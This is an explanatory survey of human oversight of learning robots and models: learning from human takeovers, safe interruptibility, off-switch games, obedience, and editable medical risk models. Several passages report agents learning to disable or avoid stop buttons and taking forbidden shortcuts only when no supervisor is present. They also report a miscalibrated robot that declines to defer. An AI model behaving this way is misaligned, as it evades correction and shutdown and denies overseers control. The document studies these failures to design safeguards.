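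Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but not to zero. A program that is rewarded for an error will keep trying variations of it, so it will tend to find whatever its blocker misses.

They also worked out how long a person has to watch:

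time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days. Somebody must therefore watch a safer program for longer to collect enough errors to train a blocker.

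### When people step in, and how well they steer

Methods that learn from takeovers rely on assumptions about the people who take over. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. For comparison, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with an estimate of how good each movement was.

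People tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost ground. Many models are built on the assumption that people step in when the robot's current movement is bad, but its movements scored about the same just before takeovers as at other times. The researchers therefore built a model that predicts interventions from the robot's progress over the last nine steps. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on bad movements. Only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened, so stalling only partly explains when people step in.

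If people mostly react when a robot is stuck, the owner might not take over from an arm that is carrying a cup of coffee quickly across the laptop's keyboard, because the arm keeps making progress until the coffee spills. The owner might take over often for harmless delays and seldom for fast, dangerous movements. The study measured progress towards a goal but not harm, so its results don't show how often this happens.

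People also steered less well than most methods assume. Their movement scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. During takeovers, people chose movements that implied taking 3.16 times as long to finish as the best movement available from the same position. In their demonstrations, the figure was 1.91 times. After 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from its goal.

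Some of the apparent clumsiness may come from the measure, which was a learned estimate and may be unreliable in the odd positions from which people had to rescue the arm. People also sometimes had a different plan from the policy's, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Copying both could pull the policy toward two good but conflicting solutions.

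### Rewarding the rescue without rewarding the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that it is better to treat a correction as a suggestion of where to explore than as an example to copy. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to every movement the person makes during a takeover. The bonus makes the policy try similar movements, and the reward for completing the task then determines whether those movements were good.

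A bonus can easily teach the wrong behavior. In reinforcement learning, the value of a movement is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. If the arm heads for the laptop and the owner takes over, the mistake leads to bonuses. Suppose the takeover lasts 10 steps with a bonus of 0.1 each, and every step into the future counts 1% less than the one before. The bonuses then add about 0.95 to the value of the movement that made the owner take over, almost as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task, so the arm would learn to head for the laptop.

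Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

task value = task reward + 0.99 × task value of the next situation

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + 0.99 × task value of the next situation

The policy learns from the optimistic value, but both estimates look ahead using only the task value, which contains no bonuses. So each of the owner's ten movements gains 0.1, and the mistake before them gains nothing. As the robot improves and people take over less, movements with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the training data, and the bonus fades by itself. The researchers also add a weak pull towards copying the person's movements.

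In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two separate estimates, but with a single estimate it fell as the bonus rose. The separation isn't perfect, because training a neural network to give one movement a higher estimate also raises its estimates for similar movements.

Four people then trained simulated arms on two tasks with six methods, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The methods were also tested on a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg. There, Q-OIL's success was 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the real arm, so the result may depend on how that person intervenes.

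Q-OIL also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model that controls two arms:

| | Reinforcement learning plus copying | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 trials | 50% of 30 trials |
| Poured coffee beans from a test tube | 30% of 10 trials | 70% of 10 trials |
| Steps under human control, backpack task | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Steps under human control, coffee task | 23.8% | 10.7% |

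The backpack result is hard to attribute to chance, but with ten trials per method, the coffee result could be due to chance. In simulation, when the researchers replaced the imperfect teacher with one that always succeeded, plain copying did nearly as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's advantage grew as the corrections got worse.

### Learning on the job

In most of this work, the robot is trained before it is deployed. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, which instead updates a large pretrained policy while a two-armed robot does its task. The robot receives a new version of the policy after about every five successful episodes, and a session takes less than an hour on eight high-end processors.

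TIDE labels each stretch of 50 steps by whether the person or the policy controlled it, and trains on both kinds. In tests, the software sets the label to "person", so the policy produces movements like those labelled "person" in training. On a task that involved inserting a screwdriver bit, the robot completed 80.0% of the stages without help, compared with 65.0% when training left out the labels and 67.5% when training used only the person's stretches. People had controlled 3.69% of the steps in the training episodes, or about 48 seconds.

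Updating during the session made little difference to the final result. Gu and colleagues compared TIDE with a version that collected takeovers for the same length of time and trained afterwards. Across 80 tests on four tasks, TIDE completed four more than that version. The main benefit of updating during the session is that an owner would see the improvement the same day.

Training a humanoid to copy human takeovers can make its policy worse. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even skilled operators in motion-capture gear hesitated or pulled the hands back while they adjusted to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger learned this hesitation and did worse than the policy it started from. ROVE splits each takeover into an adjustment phase and a recovery phase, and places the penalty for the robot's failure at the end of the adjustment. It then favours the movements that led to the best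 recoveries. Three rounds of takeovers and retraining raised success from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

UniIntervene++ reduces human effort by automating most rescues. One of its two automatic helpers steers the arm back to a recorded successful path. The other runs a task-specific routine of movements based on the objects' estimated positions. A scheduler learns when to call each helper and when to let the policy act on its own. Lin and colleagues report 89.67% average success on five tasks, with people in control for 0.77% of the training steps.

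The 0.77% figure leaves out a lot of help. People and automatic helpers together controlled the arm for 56.04% of the steps. Without the task routine, the success rate was zero in the two tasks that the researchers rechecked. People had to supply the knowledge in that routine, and the figure doesn't include the time they spent doing so.

| Study | Success after training | Human effort during training |
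|---|---|---|
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 50% and 70% on two-armed tasks | 18.1% and 10.7% of steps |
| Gu and colleagues | 80.0% of stages on the screwdriver task | 3.69% of steps in successful episodes |
| *ROVE* | 80.0% and 86.7% on humanoid tasks | A supervisor and a motion-capture operator |
| Lin and colleagues | 89.67% on average over five tasks | 0.77% of steps, plus automatic help on 55% |

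The robots and tasks differ too much to rank the systems from the table. None of these success rates measures harm, so a robot that finished the job after a near miss would score the same as one that finished without one.

### Does the correction last?

A policy that has learned to avoid a mistake can forget the lesson because it rarely sees the mistake again. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues also trained a program with heavy penalties for entering the forbidden zone, but no blocker. It mostly stayed out but never stopped entering completely. Once it avoided the zone, it had few new examples of being penalized there, and later training overwrote the old ones. To confirm this, they took a program that had mastered the game and measured how often it attempted a catastrophe. The rate was 0.012 per episode while it kept learning and 0.003 after they switched learning off. It fell to zero when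 they also removed the randomness from its choices.

The kitchen arm faces the same risk if it keeps learning. If each update had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of undoing the laptop lesson, the lesson would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving 50 updates. Gu and colleagues note that they didn't test how well TIDE's improvements last, and their system can go through eight updates in a session.

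A builder can save the starting position of every takeover and test the robot from each one after every update, using a plastic cup and a dummy laptop. One success is weak evidence, since even 20 in a row show only that the success rate is at least about 86%, at 95% confidence. If an old correction no longer works, the builder can restore the previous version of the policy and give the old recordings more weight in the next training run.

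### Does it spread too far?

The arm may also apply the lesson where it doesn't belong. In the tests of PHIL, policies that had copied late corrections backed away from errors they hadn't made. To check for this, a builder can change one thing at a time around the original correction:

| What is on the counter | What the arm should do |
|---|---|
| The laptop, where it was | Go around it |
| The laptop, at the other end | Go around it there |
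| Nothing | Take the short path |
| A chopping board where the laptop was | Take the short path |

An arm that passes only the top test has memorised a place. One that fails only the bottom test has probably learned to avoid flat objects, which is inconvenient but keeps the laptop safe. Rerunning tasks that nobody corrected, such as pouring, would show whether the training has made the arm worse at them.

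### Is the robot better, or has the person stopped watching?

Falling takeover rates are the most tempting evidence of progress, and they are ambiguous. The number of takeovers is the number of errors multiplied by the share that the person catches. Suppose the arm makes 40 harmful errors in the first month and the owner catches 80% of them, for 32 takeovers. By the fourth month there are only 8 takeovers:

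| Possible explanation | Errors | Share caught | Takeovers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm improved | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| The owner stopped watching | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |

The takeover log is identical in both cases, so the builder has to measure the errors directly to tell them apart. Gu and colleagues ran 20 tests per task with no takeovers allowed, always from the same set of starting positions, and they don't treat the falling takeover rate as a measure of the robot's ability. UniIntervene++ regularly withdraws its automatic help for a short stretch during training and checks how far the policy gets along a demonstrated path. It lengthens the stretch after several passes and shortens it after a safety failure. In a home, somebody could also review random recordings of carries in which nobody stepped in and count the errors the owner missed.

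Missed errors do more damage when the robot treats a lack of intervention as approval. If the robot carries the cup over the laptop without spilling while the owner is looking at their phone, Expert Intervention Learning counts the movement as good enough. TIDE keeps the episode as a success if somebody confirms that the cup reached the table, and trains on the path over the laptop. It would be safer to count a stretch without intervention as approval only when there is separate evidence that the person was watching, such as a hand on the control or eyes on the arm.

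## Keeping a learner from avoiding interruption, and deciding when it should defer

A machine that learns from reward can reduce how often people stop it by making fewer errors or by learning to work where nobody can reach the stop control. Both increase its reward, so reinforcement learning does not inherently favor one over the other.

Suppose the kitchen arm gets a reward of 1 for each cup it delivers and 0 when its owner stops it. The owner can reach the stop button from the left end of the counter but not from the right. Deliveries on the left are sometimes interrupted, but those on the right always finish, so the arm gradually learns to work on the right. It learns this without any wish to keep running, and it doesn't need to represent the button. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a worse case, in which a robot trying random actions blocks the way to its stop button.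 That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot may learn to repeat the action.

### How interruptions change the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the trip outside, an attempt at carrying now earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The interruptions were meant only to keep the robot dry, but they also give it an incentive to stay indoors.

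They make the point exact with a smaller example, in which each step into the future counts half as much as the one before (a discount of 0.5). The better route earns 1 at every step, so it is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.0. The worse route earns 0.9 at every step and is worth 1.8. Now suppose that people interrupt the better route at its second step at least half the time, and that an interrupted step earns nothing. The better route is then worth at most

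1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.5 = 1.75

where the last 0.5 is the value of all the later steps. A learner that counts interruptions as part of the task takes the worse route, because 1.8 is more than 1.75. From then on nobody interrupts it, which is another reason why fewer interventions don't prove that a machine has improved.

### What safe interruptibility requires

A *safely interruptible* learner comes neither to avoid nor to seek interruption. Orseau and Armstrong define it by how it would behave if nobody ever interrupted it again. As it learns, that behaviour must become as good as the best policy for the original task. The warehouse robot would meet the definition if it kept going outside, however often people fetched it in.

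The definition mentions seeking interruption because builders may try to compensate a machine for the reward it loses when stopped. If the kitchen arm earned 1 for a delivery and 1.2 for a stop, it would learn to head for the laptop so that someone would stop it.

Whether a learner has the property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every action they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

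Q-learning target = reward + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + discount × value of the next action the machine actually takes

In the small example, the best action at the second step is worth 2. An interruption forces a different action, which earns 0 and leads at best to a position worth 2, so it is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The targets for starting on the better route are then:

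| | Nobody interrupts | Somebody interrupts | Average if people interrupt half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Q-learning keeps the better route because its target never includes the forced action. Sarsa's average falls below 1.8, so it switches routes. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing only its target, which then uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

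The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A stop that always works in some situation would prevent this, so early in training the learner has to ignore some stops. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the chance that a stop takes effect on the nth visit to a situation is 1 − 1/√n, which is 90% on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. An emergency stop that fails one time in ten is unacceptable, so this kind of exploration belongs in simulation. In a real kitchen, the stop has to work every time, even though the proof then no longer strictly applies.

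The other main assumption is that the reward is correct. Safe interruptibility preserves the task as the designer wrote it, including any mistakes. If the kitchen arm's reward leaves out laptops, a safely interruptible arm will learn to carry cups over the laptop and will keep doing so however often its owner stops it.

Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealised learner, far more capable than any that a real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, so great ability doesn't by itself make a machine resist being stopped. They leave open whether builders can easily make methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values in this way, safely interruptible. Many robots learn by such methods. Another open problem is how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. A machine that acts as if the shutdown will never come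 has no reason to put the cup down beforehand. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several machines that learn side by side, where stopping one can affect what the others learn.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning programs in a simulated warehouse made of square cells. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and each step cost 1. The direct path crossed a cell where, half the time, an interruption held the program in place until the run ended at 100 steps. The program could switch the interruption off by taking a slightly longer path over a button.

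A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. However, Rainbow's result depended on the software recording the movement that actually happened when an interruption replaced the one the program had chosen, and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to do this. The builder of a kitchen arm would likewise need to log what the motors did during a stop, which may differ from the movement the policy chose.

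Another of their tests shows a drawback of ignoring forced actions. A program could drink whisky for 5 extra points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but afterwards 90% of its movements were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its targets assumed it would choose the best action next. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it. A kitchen arm whose grip sometimes slips needs to account for the slips when it picks a path, but not for its owner's interruptions, so its software has to record which of the two happened.

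Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the learner. When someone presses the stop button, the software disconnects the learner from the real cameras and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same scene. The learner continues its task there and collects its usual reward while a person steers the real machine to safety. Afterwards, a non-learning copy of the policy drives the machine back to its work before the software reconnects the learner.

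They tried this in a grid where a program earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere:

| When people used the stop | Points per run | Did the program disable the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training had finished | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulated world | 9,967 | No |

The last total includes points from the simulation because the real machine spent 263 steps away from its work or returning to it. Without the gradual return, the program disabled the stop every time in one grid layout.

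The second row suggests a much simpler remedy, which is to stop the machine from learning before anyone uses the stop button. The trained program lost 43% of its points and still did not interfere with the button, but a machine that has stopped learning can't learn from corrections.

Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that their method always works, and it requires a simulation that the learner can't distinguish from the real scene. The machine might learn to avoid the stop if the task were harder in the simulation, or to seek the stop if the task were easier. In a kitchen, the simulation would have to reproduce everything on the counter, including the laptop. The arm would then carry a simulated cup over a simulated laptop and receive its full reward for it.

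### Ignoring the intervention or learning from it

That last result is exactly what an owner who stopped the arm to save a laptop doesn't want. Methods that train on takeovers treat an intervention as information about the task, whereas safe interruptibility treats it as something outside the task. Each is right for a different reason for stepping in:

| Why the owner stepped in | What the arm should learn |
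|---|---|
| The cup was heading over the laptop | To take another path |
| The cup was tilting | To keep it level |
| The doorbell rang | Nothing |
| The owner was testing the stop | Nothing |

The owner can decide by asking whether the machine should behave differently next time in the same situation. The warehouse robot should not, because going outside was the right choice and the reward already reflected that, but in the laptop case the behavior should change because the reward left something out. The machine should not learn anything in either case about where the owner stands or how to keep them away from the button.

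Penalizing each takeover, as RLIF does, makes these lessons hard to separate, because the arm can escape the penalty either by going around the laptop or by waiting until the owner leaves the room. Leike and colleagues tested a similar choice. Their two programs lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present, as one was in half the runs. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. To check for this, a builder can have the arm repeat the same carrying task past a dummy laptop, with somebody at the counter and with the room empty, and compare the paths.

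*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) keeps a program from learning to avoid interruption by training it on a person's preferences instead of on rewards it could lose. In unfamiliar situations, the program offers the person two possible actions and takes the one they prefer. At other times, it records short clips of its behaviour and asks which of two clips is better. It then learns to predict these preferences. An interruption takes away nothing that the program could learn to protect, and the person would never prefer a clip in which it disables the stop mechanism.

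In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the program never chose the disabling button after training on the gridworld for 50 queries. But the "person" was software that answered every query perfectly. A real owner might approve a clip of the arm moving out of reach of the stop because the movement looks harmless.

Builders could combine the two approaches by handling the stop separately from any correction. When somebody stops the arm, the software would treat the rest of that carry as missing data, so the stop neither adds nor removes reward. It would then ask the owner whether the arm had done something wrong, and use the recording as a correction only if the owner says yes. The arm would therefore miss a correction whenever the owner was too busy to answer. Q-OIL uses a similar separation when it keeps its bonuses for human movements out of its estimates of future reward.

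### When asking pays

A safely interruptible machine accepts a stop because stops don't affect what it learns. Another approach gives the machine an incentive to seek a person's decision. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the first approach indifference and the second uncertainty.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the second approach as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

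Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it asks a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 4 more because the person's answer carries information the robot lacks. Now let the person give the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

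0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth 5 when the person's error rate e is 0.1, but only 2 when e is 0.4, which is no better than acting at once. If the person pressed the switch at random, e would be 0.5 and asking would be worth only 1. The robot should therefore defer only to somebody whose answers depend on whether the action is good.

The same calculation with other probabilities shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain:

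| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless person | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, asking is worthwhile as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted. A robot that is 95% sure has no reason to consult someone who errs one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where not deferring seems right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool is sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

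In the full model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so asking them is more attractive than it would be if their error rate were constant. But designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't pick useful actions to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The game also leaves out the attention that each question takes from the person. If that attention were worth 1 point, asking in the first example would stop being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4. In the game, the person's answer is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out some other way, it might do better to disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

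### A robot that is wrongly sure

The argument for deferring depends on the robot's uncertainty being well founded. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error leaves a robot with no reason to defer. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. With probability 0.1, its software contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it prefers that action whatever it learns from an order about the person's wishes.

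The disaster happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since the most anyone can gain is 2, the person would do better without the robot. Giving it the option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from doing so.

Carey then replaces the robot's choice with a stop that works whatever the robot calculates. The person orders the safe action and presses the stop if the robot disobeys. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This advantage disappears if the robot can avoid the places where the stop works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the robot gives up by shutting down, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the stop slightly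 lowers or raises its total reward.

Carey concludes that relying on one small, verified part of the machine is better than relying on everything it has inferred about people. This supports keeping the stop circuit separate from the policy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result about the software, that no single reward can secure every property its definition of corrigibility requires in all the situations it considers. It proposes separate safety objectives that rank above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

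### A person who can't see what the robot sees

Even a faultless person may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

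| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on an old system and agree on a new one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code. It would therefore skip the question about the old code even though the user makes no mistakes and wants the same outcome as the assistant.

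Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, more information doesn't always lead to more deference. In a variant with three system versions, telling the user the exact version raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less often. But if it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person without lowering the payoff.

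Displays and previews can therefore also show people what they have missed. Suppose the arm's camera detects a laptop that a cereal box hides from the owner. The owner might reasonably tell the arm to go straight ahead. Showing them the laptop is safer than letting the arm overrule them. The arm also needs information about what the owner has seen. *Human Control* (2023) includes this among its conditions for a value-learning machine to shut down when it should. Without it, the arm can't distinguish an owner who accepts the risk from one who hasn't noticed it.

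### How obedient a robot should be

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from stops to orders in general. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model is right, the second robot does better in the long run, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

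The result reverses when the robot's model is missing something that matters. Suppose the arm's model includes only path length, and the arm can choose between paths of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 metres. The owner orders the 1.2-metre path because it goes around the laptop. Somebody who likes short paths would choose 1.0 metres and somebody who likes long ones would choose 1.5, so the model can't explain the order. The arm treats the order as a mistake and takes another path. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

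Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more and still learned to do well, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This advice has a drawback when a robot learns from people's pushes, because more features give it more ways to learn something the person didn't intend.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period. For example, the robot follows its first ten orders while its software checks whether it would have followed each one anyway. If it would have refused several, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this protected robots with missing features, and the others did no worse in the long run. Carey objects that such a check leaves the robot exposed to every type of error the check wasn't designed to detect. Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models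 are better.

Some orders are plainly wrong, however. Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, imagines a forgetful owner who tells a care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer, and a preschooler who tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. In Briggs and Scheutz (2015), *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, the two researchers describe a first mechanism that lets a robot reject an order and explain why. Their robot considers five questions, according to Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’*:

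1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Is this the right time?
4. Does the speaker's role entitle them to ask?
5. Would it break a rule or norm?

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot declined to walk forward because it might have been harmed. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. If a robot politely says it doubts that throwing a ball is ideal, a child may think that throwing it is allowed.

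### Treating a stop differently from an order

In all these cases the robot refuses an order to do something, so the clothes stay dry and the ball stays indoors. If a machine refuses an order to stop, it keeps moving, possibly towards the person who pressed the button.

Ignoring a necessary stop therefore does more harm than obeying a needless one. Suppose that obeying a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, because some coffee goes cold, and that ignoring a necessary one does 100. If p is the share of stops that are necessary, ignoring a stop does 100p units of harm on average and obeying it does 1 − p. Ignoring it does less harm only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%, so even a person who is wrong nine times out of ten should be able to stop the arm. The policy shouldn't make this calculation itself, because it may be the faulty part.

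A workable rule is for the machine to obey every stop command without judging it, but to check every order to act. It may refuse an unsafe order, but it has to give its reason and either stay still or carry on with something safe. If freezing is dangerous, the stop command should lead to an approved exit state. For example, a stop button for the toddler in the car could make the car pull over somewhere safe without giving the child control of the steering. Milli and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving.

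### Who has authority

IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that nobody expects computers to obey everyone who comes across them, and that robots can't either. But the person closest to the danger may be a guest whom the arm has never seen. The amount of authority someone needs should depend on what they want to do:

| Action | Who may do it |
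|---|---|
| Stop the arm with the button | Anyone who can reach it |
| Stop it remotely | People the owner has registered |
| Give it a task or take over | People the owner has authorised and shown how |
| Restart it after a stop | An authorised person who has checked the area |
| Change its behaviour permanently | The owner, or somebody the owner has named |

Orseau and Armstrong likewise intend interruptions to come only through channels the designers specify, such as a digitally signed message. Without such a check, anyone on the internet could halt the arm halfway through pouring. A guest's push should move the arm immediately, but the change should expire when the arm finishes carrying the object, unless the owner keeps it. The software should also record who taught each lasting lesson so that the owner can find and undo it.

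Authorised people can still disagree. If one says "go" and another presses stop, the stop should take priority, and the first person shouldn't be able to restart the arm from another room. The same conflict arises when a manager wants a faster production line and a worker standing beside it presses stop. The worker's stop should hold until somebody has looked at the machine.

Lasting corrections need a different rule, because combining them can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose one flatmate teaches the arm to carry coffee past the laptop on the left, and the other teaches it to go past on the right. Software that averages the two paths would carry the coffee over the keyboard. If the difference is a matter of taste, such as how full to pour a cup, the arm can keep separate settings for each person. If it affects somebody's safety or property, the arm should keep the more cautious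 setting and tell both people that their instructions conflict. If the coffee drinker then wants the short path back, the laptop's owner should decide.

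## Letting people inspect and edit the model

Many learned systems only give advice or make decisions, such as estimating a patient's risk of dying or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Their overseers can't correct them with a physical push, as they could a robot. A doctor can overrule the model's estimate for one patient, but the model will make the same error with the next similar patient unless somebody edits it. That person has to find the part of the model that causes the error and work out what else changing it will affect.

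### A model that learned asthma is protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project decided against its most accurate models, which were neural networks.

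One of the other models consisted of readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

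The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input one weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

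### How an additive model works

An *additive model* keeps this readability but can learn more complicated patterns. Each input contributes its own amount, called a term, and the model adds them up:

log-odds of death = baseline + age term + asthma term + … + blood pressure term

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. A positive term raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it. Each term's graph can bend, so the predicted risk can stay flat up to age 50 and rise steeply after 66. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer.

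They trained such a model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. They measured accuracy by how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where guessing would score 0.5. The additive model scored 0.857, logistic regression 0.843, and two less readable methods 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but the additive model was no less accurate here than the less readable methods.

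The model had learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed two patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients too had received earlier or more intensive care.

Suppose, with invented figures, that everything except asthma gives a patient log-odds of −2.0. The risk is then

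1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.0)) = 11.9%

An asthma term of −0.7 lowers the log-odds from −2 to −2.7 and the predicted risk from 11.9% to 6.3%. If the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, it sends this patient home. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the predicted risk returns to 11.9% and the hospital admits the patient.

An asthma term of zero may still be too low, since asthma probably raises the risk for patients who don't get intensive care. A term of +0.5 would give a predicted risk of 18.2%. The right term can't be determined from the records, because they contain few asthma patients who didn't get that care.

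### What else the edit changes

Patients with asthma often wheeze, and the model has a term for wheezing too. Suppose that the same patients in the records had both. Training could then divide the −0.7 between the two terms in any way without changing a single prediction:

| Asthma term | Wheezing term | Risk before the edit | What the doctor does | Risk after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0 | 6.3% | Sets asthma to zero | 11.9% |
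| −0.35 | −0.35 | 6.3% | Sets asthma to zero | 8.7% |
| +0.3 | −1.0 | 6.3% | Leaves asthma alone, because it looks right | 6.3% |

In the last two rows, the hospital still sends the patient home. The third model is the most dangerous because its asthma term agrees with medical knowledge, while the error is in its wheezing term.

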